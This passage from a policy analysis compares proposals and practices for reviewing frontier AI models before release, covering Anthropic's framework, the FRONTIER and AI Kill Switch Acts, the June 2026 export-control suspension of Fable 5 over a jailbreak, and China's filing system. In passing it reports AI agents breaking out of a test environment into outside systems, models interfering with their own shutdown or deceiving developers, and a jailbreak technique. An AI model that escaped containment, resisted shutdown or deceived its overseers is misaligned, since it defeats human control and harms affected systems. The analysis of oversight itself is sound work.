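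Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release. He had supported transparency laws while the dangers were uncertain, but he considered Mythos proof that the dangers had arrived. Under his proposal, a government agency or an authorised private body would test the largest models for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The blocking power would cover only these four risks and would include safeguards against political favouritism.

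Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency could act if:

- the developer had not published a required report or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
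- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on new models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already on the market.

Anthropic also offers lawmakers several ways to restrain the agency. One would make it go to court for every remedy, with a faster procedure or temporary measures if the danger was imminent. Another would stop it from acting on its own assessment of a risk. This would protect developers from biased officials, but if the agency's scientists found a danger that the evaluator had missed, the agency could be unable to act unless it showed some other fault, such as inadequate access.

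Amodei compares his proposal with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can put it into service, but Anthropic's framework requires no such certification. The evaluator reviews a risk report that the developer must publish every six months, so the developer could release a model between reviews. The agency would have to find a violation and act on it to stop the release.

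OpenAI has since moved towards binding rules. On 9 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted to work with Congress on mandatory rules based on what models can do. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among OpenAI's proposals. A gate could mean that a developer must complete the tests or that it must pass them, and only a requirement to pass would amount to a licence. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) adds that the company was worried about AI speeding up its own development.

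### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has produced more detailed proposals. In early June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act, which ArcaMax describes as a 269-page discussion draft for public comment. Developers with revenue above $500 million would face independent audits every six months, and CAISI would receive $100 million a year for three years, according to Your AI Reference (2026). That annual amount is almost seven times CAISI's present budget.

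On 23 July Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's core rules on frontier models as a separate bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill still before House committees in early September.

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license private "independent verification organizations" rather than the models themselves. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to respond but could launch the model without the verifier's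 consent.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use, even if the developer had never offered the model to the public.

Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March. The developer could ask for a hearing until 11 March. The Secretary would then have up to 30 days to decide and would bear the burden of justifying the order, which would lapse by 15 April. To continue the suspension, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with a written finding. That order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. A court could review the facts only after the final order, so a company might lose six weeks of sales before a judge heard its case. By comparison, the two models that Anthropic withdrew in June were offline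 for 18 days.

The bill would also bar officials, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a model on the grounds that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is partly a response to the use of export controls against Anthropic. But officials could argue that the clause didn't apply if they cited foreign access to sensitive technology rather than imminent catastrophe.

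States could no longer impose their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless the federal rules are at least as strict as the strongest measures in its own framework.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

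Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced another bill on the same day. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Lieu's office, 2026) describes a power to slow or shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is narrower, because the Homeland Security Secretary could give an order only after an incident, such as a system interfering with its own shutdown, or unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

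The bill would not count incidents during structured testing. It is unclear whether this exception would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test but did its damage outside the test environment. The bill describes testing as taking place in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exception ended when the agents got out.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. This would give the company a definite answer, whereas a company in China whose filing remains open has no refusal to challenge.

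| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Evidence needed | Time limit on a stop | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill of 2025 | Energy Department, indirectly | Failure to take part in its tests | None | None in the text |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, perhaps only through a court | One of four listed violations | Not specified | Expedited court review |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk, preliminary at first | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Hearing, then court after a final order |
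| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Finding that an incident has occurred | None | Reconsideration, or a federal appeals court within 60 days |

The Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced another bill, the Secure AI Development Act, on 21 July. It would create a framework for testing models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

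### Feasibility and open models

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued against licensing altogether in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. A licence restrains only the developers that apply for one, and a criminal group or hostile state won't apply. To keep a dangerous ability away from them, governments would have to stop everyone from training or copying models that have it. The knowledge is already widespread and the cost of matching any given model keeps falling, so enforcement would eventually require intrusive control over computers around the world. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the things that attackers target.

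Open models strengthen this argument. Kimi K3's weights are already on private machines, and the US government can't make the model's Chinese developer apply for an American licence. MacCarthy suggests requiring cloud providers and websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to check that foreign open models have passed US safety tests before hosting them. This could keep such models off the main American platforms, but people could still download them elsewhere.

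Supporters can reply that even a temporary delay is worth having because it gives defenders time. David Sacks estimates the American lead over China at six to nine months. That is long enough to fix many software flaws, but probably too short to prepare for a new biological weapon. Anthropic accepts part of the objection. Half of its framework concerns defences that would be useful against biological and cyber attacks no matter who had built the model. Licensing is therefore better justified as a way to delay the spread of an ability than as a way to prevent it.

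Licensing rules based on training compute can miss dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, increasingly dangerous models would fall below the threshold unless Congress changed the law. Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations and suggests that lawmakers may later need one based on capabilities.

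### Concentration and capture

Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that licences would leave the market to a few companies. If thousands of products depended on the same model, one security flaw could affect them all, and the model's developer would have great influence over what people read and write.

Large companies may want licensing to limit competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicts that Amodei's critics will accuse him of trying to protect Anthropic's dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares his approach to brand-name drug companies writing approval rules that keep generic drugs off the market. Fortune (2026) reports similar doubts about why OpenAI requested stricter rules in California.

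A company's self-interest doesn't prove that its proposal is wrong, and the thresholds partly answer the concern that regulation would favor large companies. The FRONTIER Act would impose its most expensive duty on companies with revenue above $5 billion, so a startup would face lighter rules than the companies lobbying for them. A fixed approval cost, by contrast, hurts the smallest applicant most.

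The thresholds help open models less. The Senate bill would let a developer publish a model's weights after cooperating with the tests, but a system that required lasting safeguards would be harder for that developer to satisfy, since users can remove safeguards from an open model. A company with a closed model could meet such a requirement by monitoring its customers. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the benefits of open release, such as competition and independent research, justify accepting a higher risk. A rule that weighs benefits against risks would at least allow that argument.

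### Standards that nobody can yet measure

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They argue that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing each need technical methods and institutions that may not exist, and that a rule that serves one aim can damage another. For example, a strict licence might reduce misuse but concentrate the market. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who proposed a national registry with Hadfield, co-wrote the paper, so support for registration does not necessarily mean support for licensing.

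Amodei provides evidence for this argument from Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He says a fixed list of requirements can easily direct 95 per cent of compliance work to things that matter little while omitting some of the largest risks. A company can revise its policy much more easily than legislators can revise a law. He now thinks the four risks he names are definite enough for legislation.

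Limiting a licence to four risks makes the regulator's task smaller, but the regulator still needs a standard. Suppose a model covered by the FRONTIER Act would bring benefits worth $50 billion a year and could contribute to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the expected loss is $10 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Two competent verifiers could choose these different figures, and no existing test could settle which was right. This is the Knightian uncertainty that Carpenter and Ezell describe. A narrower standard, such as whether an agent can break into a particular kind of network, would be easier to apply but would catch fewer dangers.

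### Political abuse

Officials could also use licensing to reward friends and punish critics. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while secretly denying it to the Democrats.

The center nevertheless thinks Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, similarly argues that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress must write proper standards and a process. Their reasoning is a better answer to the objection than a promise that officials will be fair. The administration has already used older laws to restrict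 models, so the danger of abuse exists even without a licensing law.

### The precedents behind the proposals

The proposals draw mostly on the regulation of other dangerous industries. In 2023 Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities, and Marcus cited the FDA. In an essay, Amodei compares today's models with cars, aircraft and drugs, and says later ones may be more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons. He admires drug regulation only in part, since the essay also calls for faster approval of medicines developed with AI. He discusses China as a target of chip export controls but does not mention its AI filing system.

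The 2023 Senate framework called for limiting US exports of AI to China. The 2025 Senate bill describes foreign adversaries, a legal category that includes China, as actors that might turn a model into a weapon. The FRONTIER Act's closest source is American state law. Its definition of a serious incident shares with New York's an unusual condition about models that deceive their developers.

MacCarthy mentions China's pre-launch review but does not suggest that the United States copy it. He hopes Beijing might adopt safety certification like the kind he proposes for the United States, or rely on the American system.

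## The US release reviews of 2026

The Trump administration began reviewing new models while Congress was still considering its bills. The process started in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company thought the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards, and that only a handful of organisations could use it.

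By late May the White House seemed ready to respond with an executive order and had invited leading AI executives. It then abruptly postponed the signing, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change was that developers would give officials up to 30 days with a model instead of the draft's 90. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, press reports described the shorter period as critical to winning over a sceptical industry.

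### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computers. Agencies must protect government systems and set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. They must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Early access to a model under the order therefore lets officials examine it and lets defenders start working with it before attackers do.

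The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers section 3 the most consequential part for AI developers. The section starts with a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides when a model's score makes it a covered frontier model. Because the benchmark tests only cyber skills, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

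Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn its score. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that the label "isn't voluntary at all" because a company can neither see nor contest the test behind it. He accepts that a company can still decline to hand over its model. The NSA can also hardly test an unreleased model without the developer's help, which limits the force of his complaint in practice.

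A participating developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and works with officials to choose those partners. Tom's Hardware points out that this gives the government a say in which firms get a model early.

Just Security notes that the order doesn't describe the 30 days as a wait before public release, although many press reports did. A developer planning to give its partners a model on 1 September, for example, could give officials access on 2 August. The order doesn't specify how long the partners then have exclusive access, and it doesn't define a trusted partner.

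The order also doesn't say what happens if officials find something alarming. It sets no pass mark and gives nobody the power to delay a launch. Section 3(c) likewise disclaims mandatory licensing, but it says only that nothing "in this section" authorises a licence. Section 5 preserves all powers that other laws give to government departments and adds that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer therefore couldn't sue over a breach of section 3(c), and the Commerce Department could still use export law, as it did ten days later.

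### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that use it for cyber defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block requests that look dangerous.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. A Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore describes a requirement to obtain US permission before giving any foreign national access. The two descriptions are compatible, since requiring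 permission bars access until permission is granted. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department had not made its legal basis public when Rozenshtein analysed the case three days later. He thought it had most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which it administers under a 2018 law. The regulations cover "technology" as well as physical goods, and treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without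 public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein believes the Anthropic case was the first in which the government enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

He finds the authority plausible, but stronger for some of what the letter apparently covered than for the rest. Suppose a programmer in Germany pastes some code into Fable 5 and asks what is wrong with it.

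- The model's weights stay on the servers, so a control on exporting weights wouldn't affect this user. It would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.
- The answer does reach Germany. If it contained information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, the department could argue that the answer was controlled technology. It could hardly say that of advice on a spreadsheet formula.
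- The department would have the most trouble with a ban on using the model at all, because export law has not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers. In January the House passed a bill to extend it to remote access, which suggests that members thought the existing law fell short.

To defend a complete ban, the department would therefore have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

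### Two accounts of one bypass

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, had found a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). Rozenshtein reports the administration's side as told by David Sacks, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export control was a reluctant last resort. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

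Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a different reason, which an official gave Axios: Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. This reason would have applied even if Anthropic had repaired the flaw on the first day. A third explanation, that a group linked to China might use the jailbreak, rests on anonymous sources, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats it as unconfirmed.

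Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that those flaws were minor and already known. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, no developer could release a frontier model, because nobody knows how to make one that resists every jailbreak.

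Anthropic published its test results on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from Moonshot, found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the first statement. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not have got from other models.

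Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But it named the models and the task in its results, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests, and the administration published no similarly detailed evidence. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, which belongs to the same department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a weakness, so CAISI's reported view does not prove the department wrong, but it makes the case for removing the model from every customer harder to understand.

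Part of the trouble was that the two sides had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score very low on added ability and probably low on the range of attacks. It might score higher on the last two points, because the technique was little more than an ordinary request. An official who gave more weight to ease of use could in good faith have been more alarmed than the company.

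### What came back and what stayed private

The government restored access in stages.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Offline | Approved for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
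| 1 July | Available worldwide | Restored for the US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

Before the return, Anthropic worked with officials to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often, which hinders ordinary programmers.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reports. In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick said he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, according to DW. The Next Web adds that the company agreed to help develop standards for future models and to report malicious activity to the government.

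The government explained more than Sexton's complaint about its silence suggests. But Lutnick listed Anthropic's promises without saying which danger had justified the ban or how officials knew that danger had passed. The department imposed and lifted the ban by private letter, and the public knows about the first letter mainly from the company that received it. Amazon's report has also remained private. Outsiders can't tell whether the ban ended because of the new classifier, Anthropic's promises, stronger government defences or complaints from industry.

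### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day officials approved Mythos 5 for its first US users, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said that it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities, that it had told officials who the partners were, and that officials had asked for the limited launch. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, which collected these statements, thinks OpenAI had the treatment of Anthropic in mind when it agreed to the limited launch.

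The request delayed OpenAI by at least 12 days. The government made it before finishing the voluntary framework that the June order called for, so OpenAI had no written procedure setting out how long the limited phase would last or what would end it.

Sexton suspects that officials would have treated a comparable OpenAI model more kindly. They did restrict one, GPT-5.6, within two weeks. But OpenAI agreed to wait, so its case doesn't show whether officials would have used export controls against a company they liked better.

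### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework on 1 August, the order's deadline. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they showed it that month to a selected group of companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. The text was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it on 13 October.

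The framework reportedly exempts open models, though its coverage is unconfirmed. If it does, it leaves out the releases that nobody can undo. Conner also asks who has access to the framework and whether developers that use it may share models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would remove an experienced second examiner, the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

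Officials could publish the deadlines, the conditions for becoming a trusted partner and the name of the person who settles disagreements without revealing any test questions. Keeping the benchmark itself secret is defensible, because developers could train on it and attackers could learn which skills worry the NSA. But a small developer that hasn't seen the procedure can't plan a launch around it, which puts it at a disadvantage to a large competitor that attended the preview.

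### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump now prefers the name "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the accord isn't limited to future systems. None of the reported commitments gives officials a say over a launch, and no law makes them binding.

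So far the accord has led to at least one meeting between officials and the signatories, according to CNA, and a 31 December deadline for hiring auditors. The accord's value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine and whether anyone outside the companies can read the results.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too. Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton must develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats",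 quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, which could mean anything from advice to hospitals to rules on model releases.

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that three weeks later the Force was still working out the government's relationship with developers. Meanwhile, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies report how they use AI to build new models, which the June order doesn't cover.

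The clearest public result since then has come from the Justice Department. On 5 November it set up a task force to work with Clayton against foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters who might misuse or compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force polices misuse and doesn't tell developers what to do before launching a model.

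### Voluntary testing by CAISI

The United States already had a less public way of examining models before release. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, could "receive access to major new models" before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements didn't cover every frontier developer and didn't require anyone to publish the results. Anthropic says that by June 2026 it had been working with the government on such testing for nearly two years. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, government testers, the British institute, private firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards.

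Under this arrangement, scientists examine a model and tell the developer what they find, and the developer decides when to launch. The arrangement needs no new law and gives the testers no power to punish anyone. But a developer that expects a bad result can stay away, and CAISI's small budget limits how many models it can study closely. The June order's framework is also voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns that companies may decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find the dangers, and that the order provides no new money. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

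The order shifts authority from NIST to the NSA, which decides which models qualify, and leaves NIST with only a consulting role. This may bring in better hackers, but the NSA, unlike NIST, doesn't normally publish its methods.

The events of June also showed a problem unrelated to budgets. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers before the launch, but the Commerce Department still forced its model offline three days afterward. Nobody had told the company what results would be good enough, so good results did not protect it. Anthropic has nevertheless offered to do more by providing earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for the evaluators' research. This would help an underfunded agency but make it partly dependent on a company it examines, which is a reason for Congress to pay for the computing power itself.

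### Recall, request or licence

The administration says it does not license AI. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach" of working with industry, IAPP reports. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead.

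The Center for American Progress considers the framework "voluntary" in name only and sees a stark contradiction between section 3(c) and the letter to Anthropic. The contradiction is weaker on the text alone, because the section says that it doesn't itself authorise a licensing requirement, and Commerce used a different law. But developers care more about the consequences of refusing than about which law officials use. Transformer concluded after the letter that a company now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model.

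The two June cases don't support that conclusion equally. Fable 5 was already on sale when officials acted, so its removal looks more like a product recall than a refused licence. But an official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, which would make the letter a penalty for ignoring a request. The GPT-5.6 case is closer to licensing, because OpenAI held back the public launch until officials were satisfied. OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose its best product two weeks earlier, under an order that took effect immediately.

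For those weeks, "de facto licensing" is a fair description of how Washington treated the models with the strongest cyber skills. The practice resembled China's in one respect, since the CAC also turned a filing into an approval without rewriting the law. It is less clear whether the American practice has lasted. Only the companies that have read the August framework know whether it replaced improvised requests with a fixed procedure or made those requests routine.

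The legal authority for a permanent system is weak. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a compulsory permit without a statute, and that the order cites none. The essay contrasts the order with export controls, which carry civil and criminal penalties. The June letter showed how the two can work together. The order brings developers into talks, and export law gives officials something to threaten them with. That combination might last as long as companies would rather negotiate than sue. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same day, and it resumed business before a court would likely have ruled.

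Just Security expects the largest companies to benefit because they help design the framework and can become trusted partners or influence who does, while smaller firms wait. It cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which advised clients to approach agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners. However, the first company to suffer was one of the largest developers, so being an insider helps only while a company stays on good terms with officials.

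The Pentagon had been trying since February to brand Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was fighting this in court. After the letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber skills. None of this proves that officials acted out of spite, and the Center for American Progress itself allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the officials had a motive to punish Anthropic, kept their evidence private and answered to no independent reviewer, so they have no good way to show that they acted fairly.

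The last objection concerns free speech. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. It points to Trump's order against "woke AI" and to officials' attempts to punish critics. It cites no case in which officials made such a political demand, and the only known change to a model's answers concerned software flaws. Still, the Fable case shows how it could happen. Officials objected to something the model would tell its users, the company trained the model's filters to block it, and access resumed. Because the letters were private, the public would not have known if the objection had concerned an election instead of a security flaw.

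## Where the systems agree, where they differ and what each side concludes

The table below compares the Chinese and Western systems on seven questions. The row on Congress covers the 2025 Senate bill and the introduced version of the FRONTIER Act.

| System | Trigger | What developers supply | Who tests | Published standard | Can the state stop a launch? | Reasons and appeal | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
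| China's algorithm registry | Service that can influence or mobilise the public | Description, list of datasets, self-assessment | Developer | None known | No, but app stores check filings | Officials must explain what is missing | Internal and military use, most updates |
| China's generative AI filing | Same, for generative AI | Also test questions, keyword list, test accounts | Developer, then officials | Yes, on content | Yes, by leaving the filing open | No recorded refusal to explain or appeal | Internal use, dangerous capabilities |
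| US registry proposals (2023, 2024) | Size or computing power; in 2024 also high-risk fields | Description of the model; in 2024 also any test results | Developer, if anyone | None | Possibly, by withholding or cancelling registration | Not specified | Internal use (2024 version) |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation | Notice; documents on request | Developer; the AI Office may also test | Duties in the Act, voluntary code | No, but it can withdraw a model later | Commission gives reasons; EU courts can review | Smaller models; unreleased models disputed |
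| California, New York, Illinois | 10^26 operations; most duties also need high revenue | Safety framework, incidents, internal-use summaries | Developer | Developer's own framework | No | Hearing or lawsuit before a penalty | Firms with little revenue, small but capable models |
| Bills in Congress | 10^26 operations; the FRONTIER Act adds revenue and spending tests | Senate: code, data and weights on request; FRONTIER: evidence for a verifier | Energy Department; private verifiers | Senate: none; FRONTIER: benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Senate: indirectly; FRONTIER: yes, in an emergency | Senate: none in the text; FRONTIER: hearing, then court | Models trained with less computing power |
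| US review of 2026 | NSA decision, using a secret cyber benchmark | Up to 30 days' access, voluntarily | Government | None | Not under the order; in practice, through requests and export law | None required | Biological risk, internal use, reportedly open models |

China's generative AI filing and the American review are the only systems here that have held back a launch, and they also have the weakest rules on giving reasons and allowing appeals. This is probably because officials in both countries acquired the power through practice. When legislators openly grant a power to refuse, they usually also decide how officials must use it and who can overrule them. Officials who hold back a launch by leaving a file open or making a request have no such procedure to follow. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, which looks harsher than a voluntary review, but it would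 also let the developer take the Secretary to court.

China does better on published standards. Hogue-Spears writes, "China publishes its gate. Washington preserves its legal deniability," and argues that companies can prepare for a test they can read. His example is Baidu, which released its chatbot Ernie Bot on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the generative AI measures took effect. But Baidu is a large company that later helped to write the test standard, so its speed is weak evidence of what a small firm could manage. Hogue-Spears also overstates how much China publishes, since officials keep their own test questions secret and provincial offices often want higher scores than the standard requires.

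In five of the seven rows, the developer runs the first tests. The Western and Chinese systems therefore share a weakness, because officials in both depend heavily on evidence from the company they are judging. The American review is an exception because government testers examine the model themselves, but they see only the models that companies bring to them.

Graylin and Rosenwasser compare the same regions by how far each government has put its rules into force. They mark Chinese review before launch as "enforced" and the American and European versions as "phasing in". These labels wrongly suggest that Europe is moving towards the same rule as the other two. The Commission has had its full powers over these models since August 2026, and those powers don't include a veto before launch.

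### What would prove borrowing

Nothing in the public texts suggests that Western drafters copied a Chinese rule. The June order, as printed in the Federal Register, doesn't mention China. Biden's 2023 order is a closer precedent, and the Congressional Research Service says it contained some similar tasks. The omission of China is weak evidence, though, because this administration would hardly have credited Beijing with the idea. Sheehan recalls that Trump cancelled the first signing because he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

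A drafting memo or sworn testimony would be much better evidence of influence, as would an unusual feature that appears in both rules but in no closer precedent. For example, the FRONTIER Act and New York's law both have a condition about models that deceive their developers, so one probably influenced the other. No Western law shares a similarly unusual feature with China's rules, such as a duty that depends on a service's power to mobilise the public.

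McKernon and colleagues knew of the Chinese registry, but they designed their own to cover what they found missing from existing ones: frontier models' capabilities, architecture, computing power and security. Their proposal therefore differs from the Chinese registry on the most important points.

China required labels on AI-generated content in 2022. By September 2023 the White House was promoting a similar idea, as Sheehan noted in Foreign Policy's *What the U.S. Can Learn From China About Regulating AI*. The timing is weak evidence that the United States borrowed the idea from China, because both governments were worried about deepfakes and could have arrived at labels separately.

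There are more signs of China borrowing from the West than of the reverse. In the same article, Sheehan wrote that Chinese policy experts consistently asked him about the latest American and European proposals and looked for ideas to adapt. The Chinese export draft of October 2026 may contain one such idea, since its threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as the one in Biden's order three years earlier. The match could be chance because the number is round, but it is more specific than any match that critics have found between a Western law and a Chinese one.

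So far, there is no proof that any Western system came from China. Drafting records could change that for the American review, whose main framework only a small group of people has read.

### Which systems work alike

Some Chinese measures have counterparts elsewhere that serve the same function. For example, China's algorithm registry corresponds to the company statements in New York and Illinois, and the Chinese filing number corresponds to the certificate in the 2024 registry proposal.

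Both governments have also turned to export law, but to control nearly opposite things. In June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that stopped foreigners from using two of its models, even though the models stayed on the company's servers. In October China's Commerce Ministry proposed licensing exports of leading Chinese models and invited public comments. Its draft would control the transfer of model weights but leave foreigners free to use models that stay on a company's servers.

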